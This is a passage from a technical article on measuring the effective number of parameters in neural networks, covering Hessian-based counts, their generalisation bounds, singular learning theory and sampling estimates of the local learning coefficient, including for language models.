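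A stronger result holds when the noise is Gaussian. Kharel and colleagues note that the expected value of trace(H⁻¹G), without the square, then equals Efron's degrees of freedom, under a technical condition. By the optimism theorem, the expected gap is exactly σ²/n times that number. In this notation, trace(H⁻¹G) is the effective number of parameters that Moody derived in 1991. The new bound is looser, but it also covers non-Gaussian noise, as long as the noise density is at least as sharply peaked, in a precise sense, as some Gaussian's.

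### What the bound assumes

The theorem applies to regression with fixed inputs and does not cover error on new inputs. It requires the trained weights to be a local minimum where H has only positive eigenvalues. It also requires the network's predictions to change with the responses according to the derivative formula, without jumps.

Kharel and colleagues show why the last condition matters with a model that has one parameter θ and one data point, f(θ) = θ + 2 sin θ. For a range of responses, the loss has two minima, where the predictions are about 3.8 and 8.7. The slope of f is zero at both, so D is zero. Without the condition, the bound would therefore be zero. But if the fitting rule chooses one minimum for low responses and the other for high ones, the average squared difference between the predictions from two independent responses is about 12. Best-subset selection got its extra degrees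 of freedom from the same kind of jump.

One experiment tested the derivative formula on a trained network with 220 weights and 64 data points, gradually changing one response at a time along 24 paths. The formula matched the actual changes in prediction on 13 paths. On six of those 13, the Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so the weights weren't at a minimum. Only seven paths met all the conditions checked, so even this small network often failed to satisfy the assumptions exactly. Retraining from scratch gave almost the same predictions as continuing from the old weights on every path, so there was no sign of large jumps.

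The residual curvature doesn't vanish either. Kharel and colleagues prove this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms. At any stationary point with non-zero weights, the residual curvature in the direction that scales all the weights together is exactly −τ, which cancels the penalty's curvature in that direction.

### How close the bound came

Their other experiments used networks with one hidden layer. With 4,096 training points, 51,712 weights and a penalty of about 0.01, the effective dimension from the Gauss–Newton part was 12.6 at initialisation and 3.5 after training. This supports computing the count at the trained weights, whereas the neural tangent kernel, a popular theory of very wide networks, uses the gradients at initialisation.

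Grouping the data also gives an upper bound on D. If the gradient vectors fall into K clusters of radius ε, the Gauss–Newton version of D is at most K + ε²/τ, because K directions span the cluster centres and the gradients vary little around them. In the same experiment with a smaller penalty, the best such bound was 598, far below the number of data points but well above the measured value of 37.

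The comparison with observed gaps puts an estimate of D into the formula with σ² = 1.

| Data | Training points | Observed gap | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 4 intrinsic dimensions | 512 | 0.553 | 1.182 |
| Synthetic, 4 intrinsic dimensions | 1,024 | 0.340 | 0.904 |
| Synthetic, 8 intrinsic dimensions | 1,024 | 0.612 | 1.008 |
| Synthetic, 8 intrinsic dimensions | 2,048 | 0.472 | 0.768 |
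| California house prices | 2,048 | 0.047 | 0.137 |
| Wine quality | 2,048 | 0.156 | 0.291 |

The scores are between 1.6 and 2.9 times the gaps, which is close for a bound of this kind. But this doesn't test the theorem, because the observed gaps are for new inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover. The penalty in the estimate of D can also differ from the one used in training, and the actual noise variance wasn't 1. The scores separate the real data sets from the synthetic ones but rank some of the synthetic ones in the wrong order.

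### Other uses of the count

Wilson, a co-author of the Maddox paper, uses γ to explain why larger networks can generalise better. Once many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, the loss is the same for all of them. Flat settings, which have a low γ, take up more of the space as the network grows, so training is more likely to end at one. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted the data, and got results competitive with ordinary training.

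Wilson also applies this explanation to linear models, where it has the difficulty that Curth and colleagues raised. Adding features never lowers γ if the penalty and the existing features stay the same, so γ can fall only if the scale of the features or the penalty changes as the model grows. Networks don't face this restriction, because a wider network learns different features. Wilson presents γ as a source of intuition and says it is "not a generalization bound in itself".

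Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) looked beyond ordinary test error in *Complexity Matters*. They computed γ for several families of image classifiers and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Networks with a lower γ generally kept more accuracy. The exceptions were the ResNet family on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the VGG family on the smaller CIFAR sets.

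They then compared ways of training networks to resist attacks. One method, which also trains against harmful changes to the weights, lowered γ by 19 to 24 per cent on average, and by 29 to 31 per cent with extra training data. Across these networks, those with a γ lower by 10 tended to keep about 5.5 percentage points more of their original accuracy under attack.

The relationship is strong, but the researchers removed outliers before fitting it. Training against changes to the weights also flattens the loss almost by design, so a fall in γ is unsurprising. Khachaturov and Mullins computed the Hessian on test images, so their γ describes a network's behaviour on those images and doesn't measure how many parameters the training data constrain. They don't claim that a low γ causes robustness.

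Some studies replace γ with the trace of the Hessian, which is easier to compute. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained a transformer with about 1.3 million weights to classify jets of particles. Adding a penalty for violating a symmetry of physics cut the trace by 88 per cent and left accuracy on the original task almost unchanged, at 94 per cent. The penalised network was more robust to noisy inputs and performed slightly better on unfamiliar particles. The Hessian results come from only one network of each kind. The trace divided by α is close to γ only if every eigenvalue is much smaller than α. One very large eigenvalue can dominate the trace but adds at most 1 to γ.

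### Following the whole training run

All these counts describe the network only at the point where training ended. Kharel and colleagues call this a limitation, because the path gradient descent takes also shapes the solution and may not end at a minimum.

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, instead treat training as a long sequence of small linear steps. For squared error and a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes the output at an input x by about

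−(η/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) g(x)ᵀg(x_i),

where all the outputs and gradients are those at the start of the step. This is linear in the responses. Adding up the steps gives the final prediction as a weighted sum of the responses plus a part that comes from the initial network. The trained network is then approximately a smoother, like ridge regression or nearest-neighbour averaging.

We can use those weights to count parameters as Curth and colleagues did for trees and linear regression, from the sum of squared weights at unseen inputs. This doesn't require a Hessian, α or a minimum. But the network learns its features from the responses, so the gradients along the path depend on the responses too, and the weights leave out that dependence. The count therefore misses some of the fitting, just as the count for trees misses the search for good splits. Jeffares and colleagues' case studies each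 cover only specific examples, so they illustrate the method but don't establish how it behaves in general.

### Large language models

There are few measurements of γ for large language models. Researchers have measured parts of their Hessian spectra, but for other purposes.

*HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, but ghost eigenvalues limited it to about ten Lanczos steps. Ten-step quadrature is exact only for polynomials up to degree 19, and none of these approximates x/(x + α) well when α is thousands of times smaller than the largest eigenvalue. An estimate of γ from ten steps could therefore be far off, even if the overall shape of the spectrum is right.

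The amount of data is another obstacle. *WinQ* estimated its spectra from 200,000 tokens (word fragments), a tiny part of what a language model trains on. γ depends on the curvature summed over all the training data, so calculating it would require multiplying the sample's eigenvalues by a very large number, which would increase any error in the many small eigenvalues by the same factor.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) bounds the error of language models using the trace of the Hessian's square root, with no α. The paper shifts the whole spectrum up until no eigenvalues are negative. This would be a bad idea with γ, because a small shift in billions of directions could add a huge number of effective parameters.

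Language models also compress well, which suggests that many of their weights are redundant. However, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the theoretical basis for estimating effective dimension from the Hessian spectrum as weak. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a new task, often works when the weights can move in only a few directions, but the paper considers it unclear how the number of directions relates to the effective dimension of the whole model. It uses the LLC instead, which doesn't assume that the loss is quadratic around the trained weights.

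## What measures complexity where the loss surface is flat to second order?

γ depends on the loss only through its second derivatives, so it misses any constraint that appears only at higher order. Suppose a model with one parameter w predicts every response as w². The noise variance is ½, and n readings happen to average exactly zero. The minus-log-likelihood is then nw⁴ plus a constant, and the best fit is w = 0. The second derivative there is zero, so γ is 0 for any prior and any amount of data.

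The data still constrain w. With a flat prior, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−nw⁴), so its width shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) if the negative log-likelihood were nw².

| Readings | Posterior standard deviation, nw² | Posterior standard deviation, nw⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.058 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00071 | 0.018 |

Taking a hundred times as many readings narrows the first posterior tenfold and the second about threefold. A Gaussian approximation based on the Hessian would leave w with its prior variance no matter how many readings we took.

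*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses Sumio Watanabe's term for such models, singular. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions of the data and its Fisher information matrix has only positive eigenvalues at every parameter setting. Any other model is singular. The w² model fails both tests, because w and −w make the same prediction and the curvature is zero at w = 0. Neural networks fail them too. For example, if a hidden neuron's output weight is zero, changing its input weights doesn't change the network's output.

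### Volume instead of curvature

Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces curvature with volume. Near a minimum of the expected loss per data point, V(ε) is the volume of parameter settings whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. For a single parameter w with excess loss w², these settings run from −√ε to √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2). If the excess loss is w⁴, V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4). The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is the exponent of ε, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. At ε = 0.0001, the two ranges have lengths of 0.02 and 0.2.

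In a regular model with k parameters, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(k/2), so the LLC is k/2. The number to compare with γ is therefore twice the LLC, and on that scale w⁴ counts as half a parameter. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the exponents add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ has an LLC of 3/4. In the model that predicts w₁ + w₂, the low-loss region is a strip. Its width is proportional to ε^(1/2) and the data don't limit its length, so the LLC is 1/2, which counts as one parameter.

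Watanabe proved that such an exponent exists for any analytic loss, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near every point. The proof uses a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka to find coordinates in which the loss is a product of even powers. The volume sometimes includes a logarithmic factor as well as the power of ε. For the loss w₁²w₂², the volume near the origin is roughly proportional to ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). The LLC at the origin is 1/2, although every entry of the Hessian is zero there.

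The LLC also avoids the main objection to Hessian-based counts, which is that rescaling a network's weights can change γ. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by factors between two positive constants, so it can change the constant in front of the power of ε but not the exponent. The two weight settings of the one-neuron network with γ values of 0.67 and 0.99 therefore both have an LLC of 1/2.

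The drawback of this invariance is that the LLC counts a direction with curvature 0.000001 the same as one with curvature 1,000. The LLC measures each direction by the exponent with which the loss rises along it, whereas γ measures how strongly the data constrain that direction.

A low LLC also does not mean that a function is simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 if the true function is the identity, but only 1/16 if it is the lookup table, because small changes in w near zero barely affect the output. They consider the example contrived, but it shows that the LLC measures complexity relative to a particular model.

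### The evidence and the error of Bayesian predictions

In a regular model with k parameters, the minus-log-evidence grows with the sample size as the training loss of the best fit plus (k/2) log n. Watanabe showed that in a singular model the learning coefficient replaces k/2. Ignoring noise, the reason is a short calculation. Write K(w) for the excess loss per data point, so that the likelihood falls off as exp(−nK). Slicing the integral by the value of K gives

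∫ exp(−nK(w)) dw = n ∫ exp(−nε) V(ε) dε.

If V(ε) = cε^LLC, the right-hand side is a constant times n^(−LLC), and minus its logarithm grows as LLC × log n. In the w⁴ example, this is the Occam factor, since the posterior width shrinks as n^(−1/4) and so contributes ¼ log n. The rule also holds for the linear model, where each non-zero eigenvalue contributes about ½ log n to ½ Σ log(1 + λ_i/α) when n is large.

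The same result gives the error on new data. Each new data point raises the minus-log-evidence by the minus-log-probability the model had assigned to it. The part due to not knowing the parameters is about LLC × (log(n + 1) − log n), or LLC/n. With k well-measured parameters, this is k/(2n), which is the excess squared error of least squares, σ²k/n, divided by 2σ².

These results hold for large samples and for predictions averaged over the whole posterior. As n grows, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the lowest LLC. Gradient descent may reach different parameters, and Lau and colleagues say that the link between the LLC and generalisation may not hold for the resulting network.

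### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Computing the volume directly is impossible in a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues use random draws. If w* is the vector of trained weights and L is the average training loss, they draw w with a density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − α‖w − w*‖²/2).

The second term keeps the draws near w*. It acts as a Gaussian prior centred there, and α is its precision. (Papers on the LLC usually write γ for this number, which has nothing to do with the effective number of parameters.) The factor β is an inverse temperature, and a value below 1 weakens the influence of the data. The estimate is

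nβ × (average of L(w) over the draws − L(w*)).

This works because the integral above, with nβ in place of n, falls as (nβ)^(−LLC). The derivative of minus its logarithm with respect to nβ is the average excess loss over the draws, which is therefore LLC/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives the LLC. For w⁴, the average excess loss is 1/(4nβ).

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n because Watanabe proved that the average loss at this temperature matches the negative log evidence to leading order. The theory restricts w to a small ball around w*, and they conjecture that the Gaussian term has the same effect under suitable conditions on α.

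### For a quadratic loss, the estimate is half of γ

Suppose the loss near w* is exactly quadratic, and the Hessian of the average loss has eigenvalues h_i. The draws then have a Gaussian distribution, with variance 1/(nβh_i + α) along direction i. A displacement u along that direction raises the loss by h_iu²/2, so the average rise is ½h_i/(nβh_i + α). Adding up the directions and multiplying by nβ gives

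estimate = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + α).

This is half of γ, with each eigenvalue scaled by the sample size and the temperature. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) derives the formula and points out the connection to MacKay's count. At β = 1, the scaled eigenvalues are the usual λ_i. At β = 1/log n, they are smaller by a factor of log n, which has the same effect as making the prior log n times more precise.

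The estimate can therefore be far from the LLC even when the sampling is perfect. In the example with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, α = 1 and 20 data points, half of γ is 1.25. The estimator with β = 1/log 20 would return 1.01, while the LLC is 2 because all four directions have some curvature. The estimate is close to the LLC only if nβh_i is much larger than α in every curved direction.

### The Hessian's rank is at most twice the LLC

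Muta and Imaizumi relate the two kinds of count in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. They prove that at any local minimum of an analytic expected loss,

rank of the Hessian ≤ 2 × LLC.

The rank is an upper bound on γ, so γ at such a minimum can't exceed twice the LLC either.

The proof uses the splitting lemma. If the Hessian has rank r, a smooth change of coordinates near the minimum turns the excess loss into ‖u‖² + Res(v), where u has r coordinates, v has the rest, and Res is a non-negative remainder with no second-order part. Without the remainder, the volume of the set of parameters with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^(r/2). Adding the remainder can only shrink this set, so the exponent with the remainder must be at least r/2. The change of coordinates doesn't affect the exponent, which proves the theorem.

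In the w⁴ model, the rank is 0 and twice the LLC is 1/2. Muta and Imaizumi give a larger example, a linear regression with 26 parameters that maps three inputs to two intermediate values and then to ten outputs. The true function needs only one intermediate value. They compare three parameter settings that all reproduce the true function exactly.

| Setting | Hessian rank | 2 × LLC |
|---|---|---|
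| First | 14 | 14 |
| Second | 21 | 21 |
| Third | 12 | 14 |

At the third setting, both sets of weights for the unused intermediate value are zero. This setting looks simpler than the first when measured by the Hessian, but the volume of good parameters around both settings shrinks with the same power of ε.

Muta and Imaizumi also bound a covering number, the smallest number of functions needed to come within a distance t of every function in a set. Their set contains the loss functions of all parameters within a small radius δ of a perfect fit. Its covering number is at most

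(1 + 2M/(t − Cδ²))^(2 × LLC),

where M and C are constants and t must be larger than Cδ². Classical bounds have the full number of parameters in the exponent. In the proof, however, the exponent is first the Hessian's rank, which the last step replaces with the larger 2 × LLC. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer the LLC to the rank.

The covering number implies a limit on the gap between training and test error near a perfect fit. The limit's main term is 96√(2 × LLC × MB/n), where B is the largest possible loss and n is the number of data points. For a model with 26 parameters, an LLC of 7 and M = B = 1, this term falls below the largest possible loss only when n exceeds about 129,000.

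They also estimated the LLC of small neural networks that output zero everywhere. With GELU, a smooth activation function, the number of large Hessian eigenvalues was at most about twice the estimate. With ReLU, which has a kink at zero and so falls outside the theorem, the results were unclear. The GELU result is weak evidence for the theorem, because the estimator returns half a soft count of large eigenvalues whenever the loss is close to quadratic.

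### Networks with known and unknown values

The best test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions, because Miki Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficients in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated several hundred such networks with random shapes and up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely followed the exact values. The estimates were just as accurate at weights found by training.

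Lau and colleagues get draws with little computation by using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a batch of data and adds random noise to every weight. If the steps are too small, the draws don't spread out enough and the estimate is too low, and if they are too large, the loss can grow without limit. The team tuned the step size and the number of steps separately for each range of network sizes, from 10,000 steps for the smallest networks to 50,000 much smaller steps for the largest.

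Their other main test used ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy, even among networks whose training loss was near zero. The true LLC of such a network is unknown, so the estimates are useful mainly for comparing networks under the same sampler settings. The researchers removed negative and diverging estimates by hand, though these were rare.

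Later studies also retune the sampler. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) studies, among other things, networks that suddenly start to generalise long after memorising their training data. Its experiments used step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.003 and chains of 400 to 2,000 steps, and α was 5 in one experiment and 1 in the others, so estimates from different experiments aren't directly comparable.

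### Language models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* estimates the LLC for Pythia, a family of open language models with saved training checkpoints. The largest model it covers has 6.9 billion parameters, and one estimate for that model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end processor. The study compares the estimates with quantisation, which stores each weight as one of a limited number of values. A simple volume argument predicts a link. If rounding may raise the loss by at most ε, a rounding cell must fit inside the low-loss region. With k weights, this takes about

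(LLC/k) × log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight.

The researchers found the smallest number of values per weight that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. This number rose with the estimated LLC over training, and straight lines fitted the selected checkpoints with an R² of at least 0.98. This is a useful independent check, but the fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities mostly rise during training, which makes a close fit easier to get. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, rather than for the number of values itself.

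The settings were nβ = 30 and α = 300. With these settings, a direction needs a curvature of 300/30 = 10 to get half its full weight in the quadratic formula. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ would add only about 0.001 to the estimate instead of 0.25. The paper lists several problems with the estimator. Theorems about SGLD assume conditions that some networks don't meet. Changing β changes the estimates, though in theory it shouldn't, and the one theoretically justified value, 1/log n, didn't give stable results. The estimates may be systematically biased, and for large transformers there are no exact values to check them against.

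Ji and colleagues measured how far the sampler moves when SGLD runs with the standard settings of a widely used library. They tested five components of a billion-parameter Pythia model and the whole model, at four training checkpoints. No chain ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. The weights had typically moved by three to seven times their usual size, depending on the step size. The sampler had in effect continued to train the model on its data, which made the LLC estimate negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 cases, although an LLC cannot be negative. Keeping the chains in the region would require an α of about 700,000, and the loss would then have almost no influence on the draws. These runs used ordinary SGLD, while *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used a version that adapts the step size for each weight, so the failure may not fully apply to its estimates.

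They therefore calculated the quadratic part of the estimate from the eigenvalues, without a sampler, for each of the model's 144 components (its attention heads and feed-forward layers) at all 154 saved checkpoints. The task required the model to close nested brackets. The loss was the divergence from the trained model's own predictions, which makes the trained weights an exact minimum.

Terms beyond the quadratic had little effect in the region where predictions stayed nearly the same. When nβ/α was 10,000, with each weight measured in units of its typical size, they added about 0.03 per cent to the LLC estimate. At the scales Ji and colleagues could measure, the LLC estimate for a component of a language model was therefore almost exactly half of γ.

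The estimate also kept growing with nβ/α, about fourfold for each tenfold increase up to a million and faster after that, as more small eigenvalues began to count. It would have levelled off if the eigenvalues had split into large ones and zeros. Any figure for the number of constrained directions in this model depends on the chosen α and β, just as γ does.

Finally, they ranked the components by estimated LLC and by the effect of removing each one from the fully trained model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on the artificial brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. They used a fairly high temperature, at which few eigenvalues are large enough to saturate. At that temperature, the ranking by estimated LLC was almost identical to the ranking by the trace of the curvature matrix, with a correlation of 0.997.
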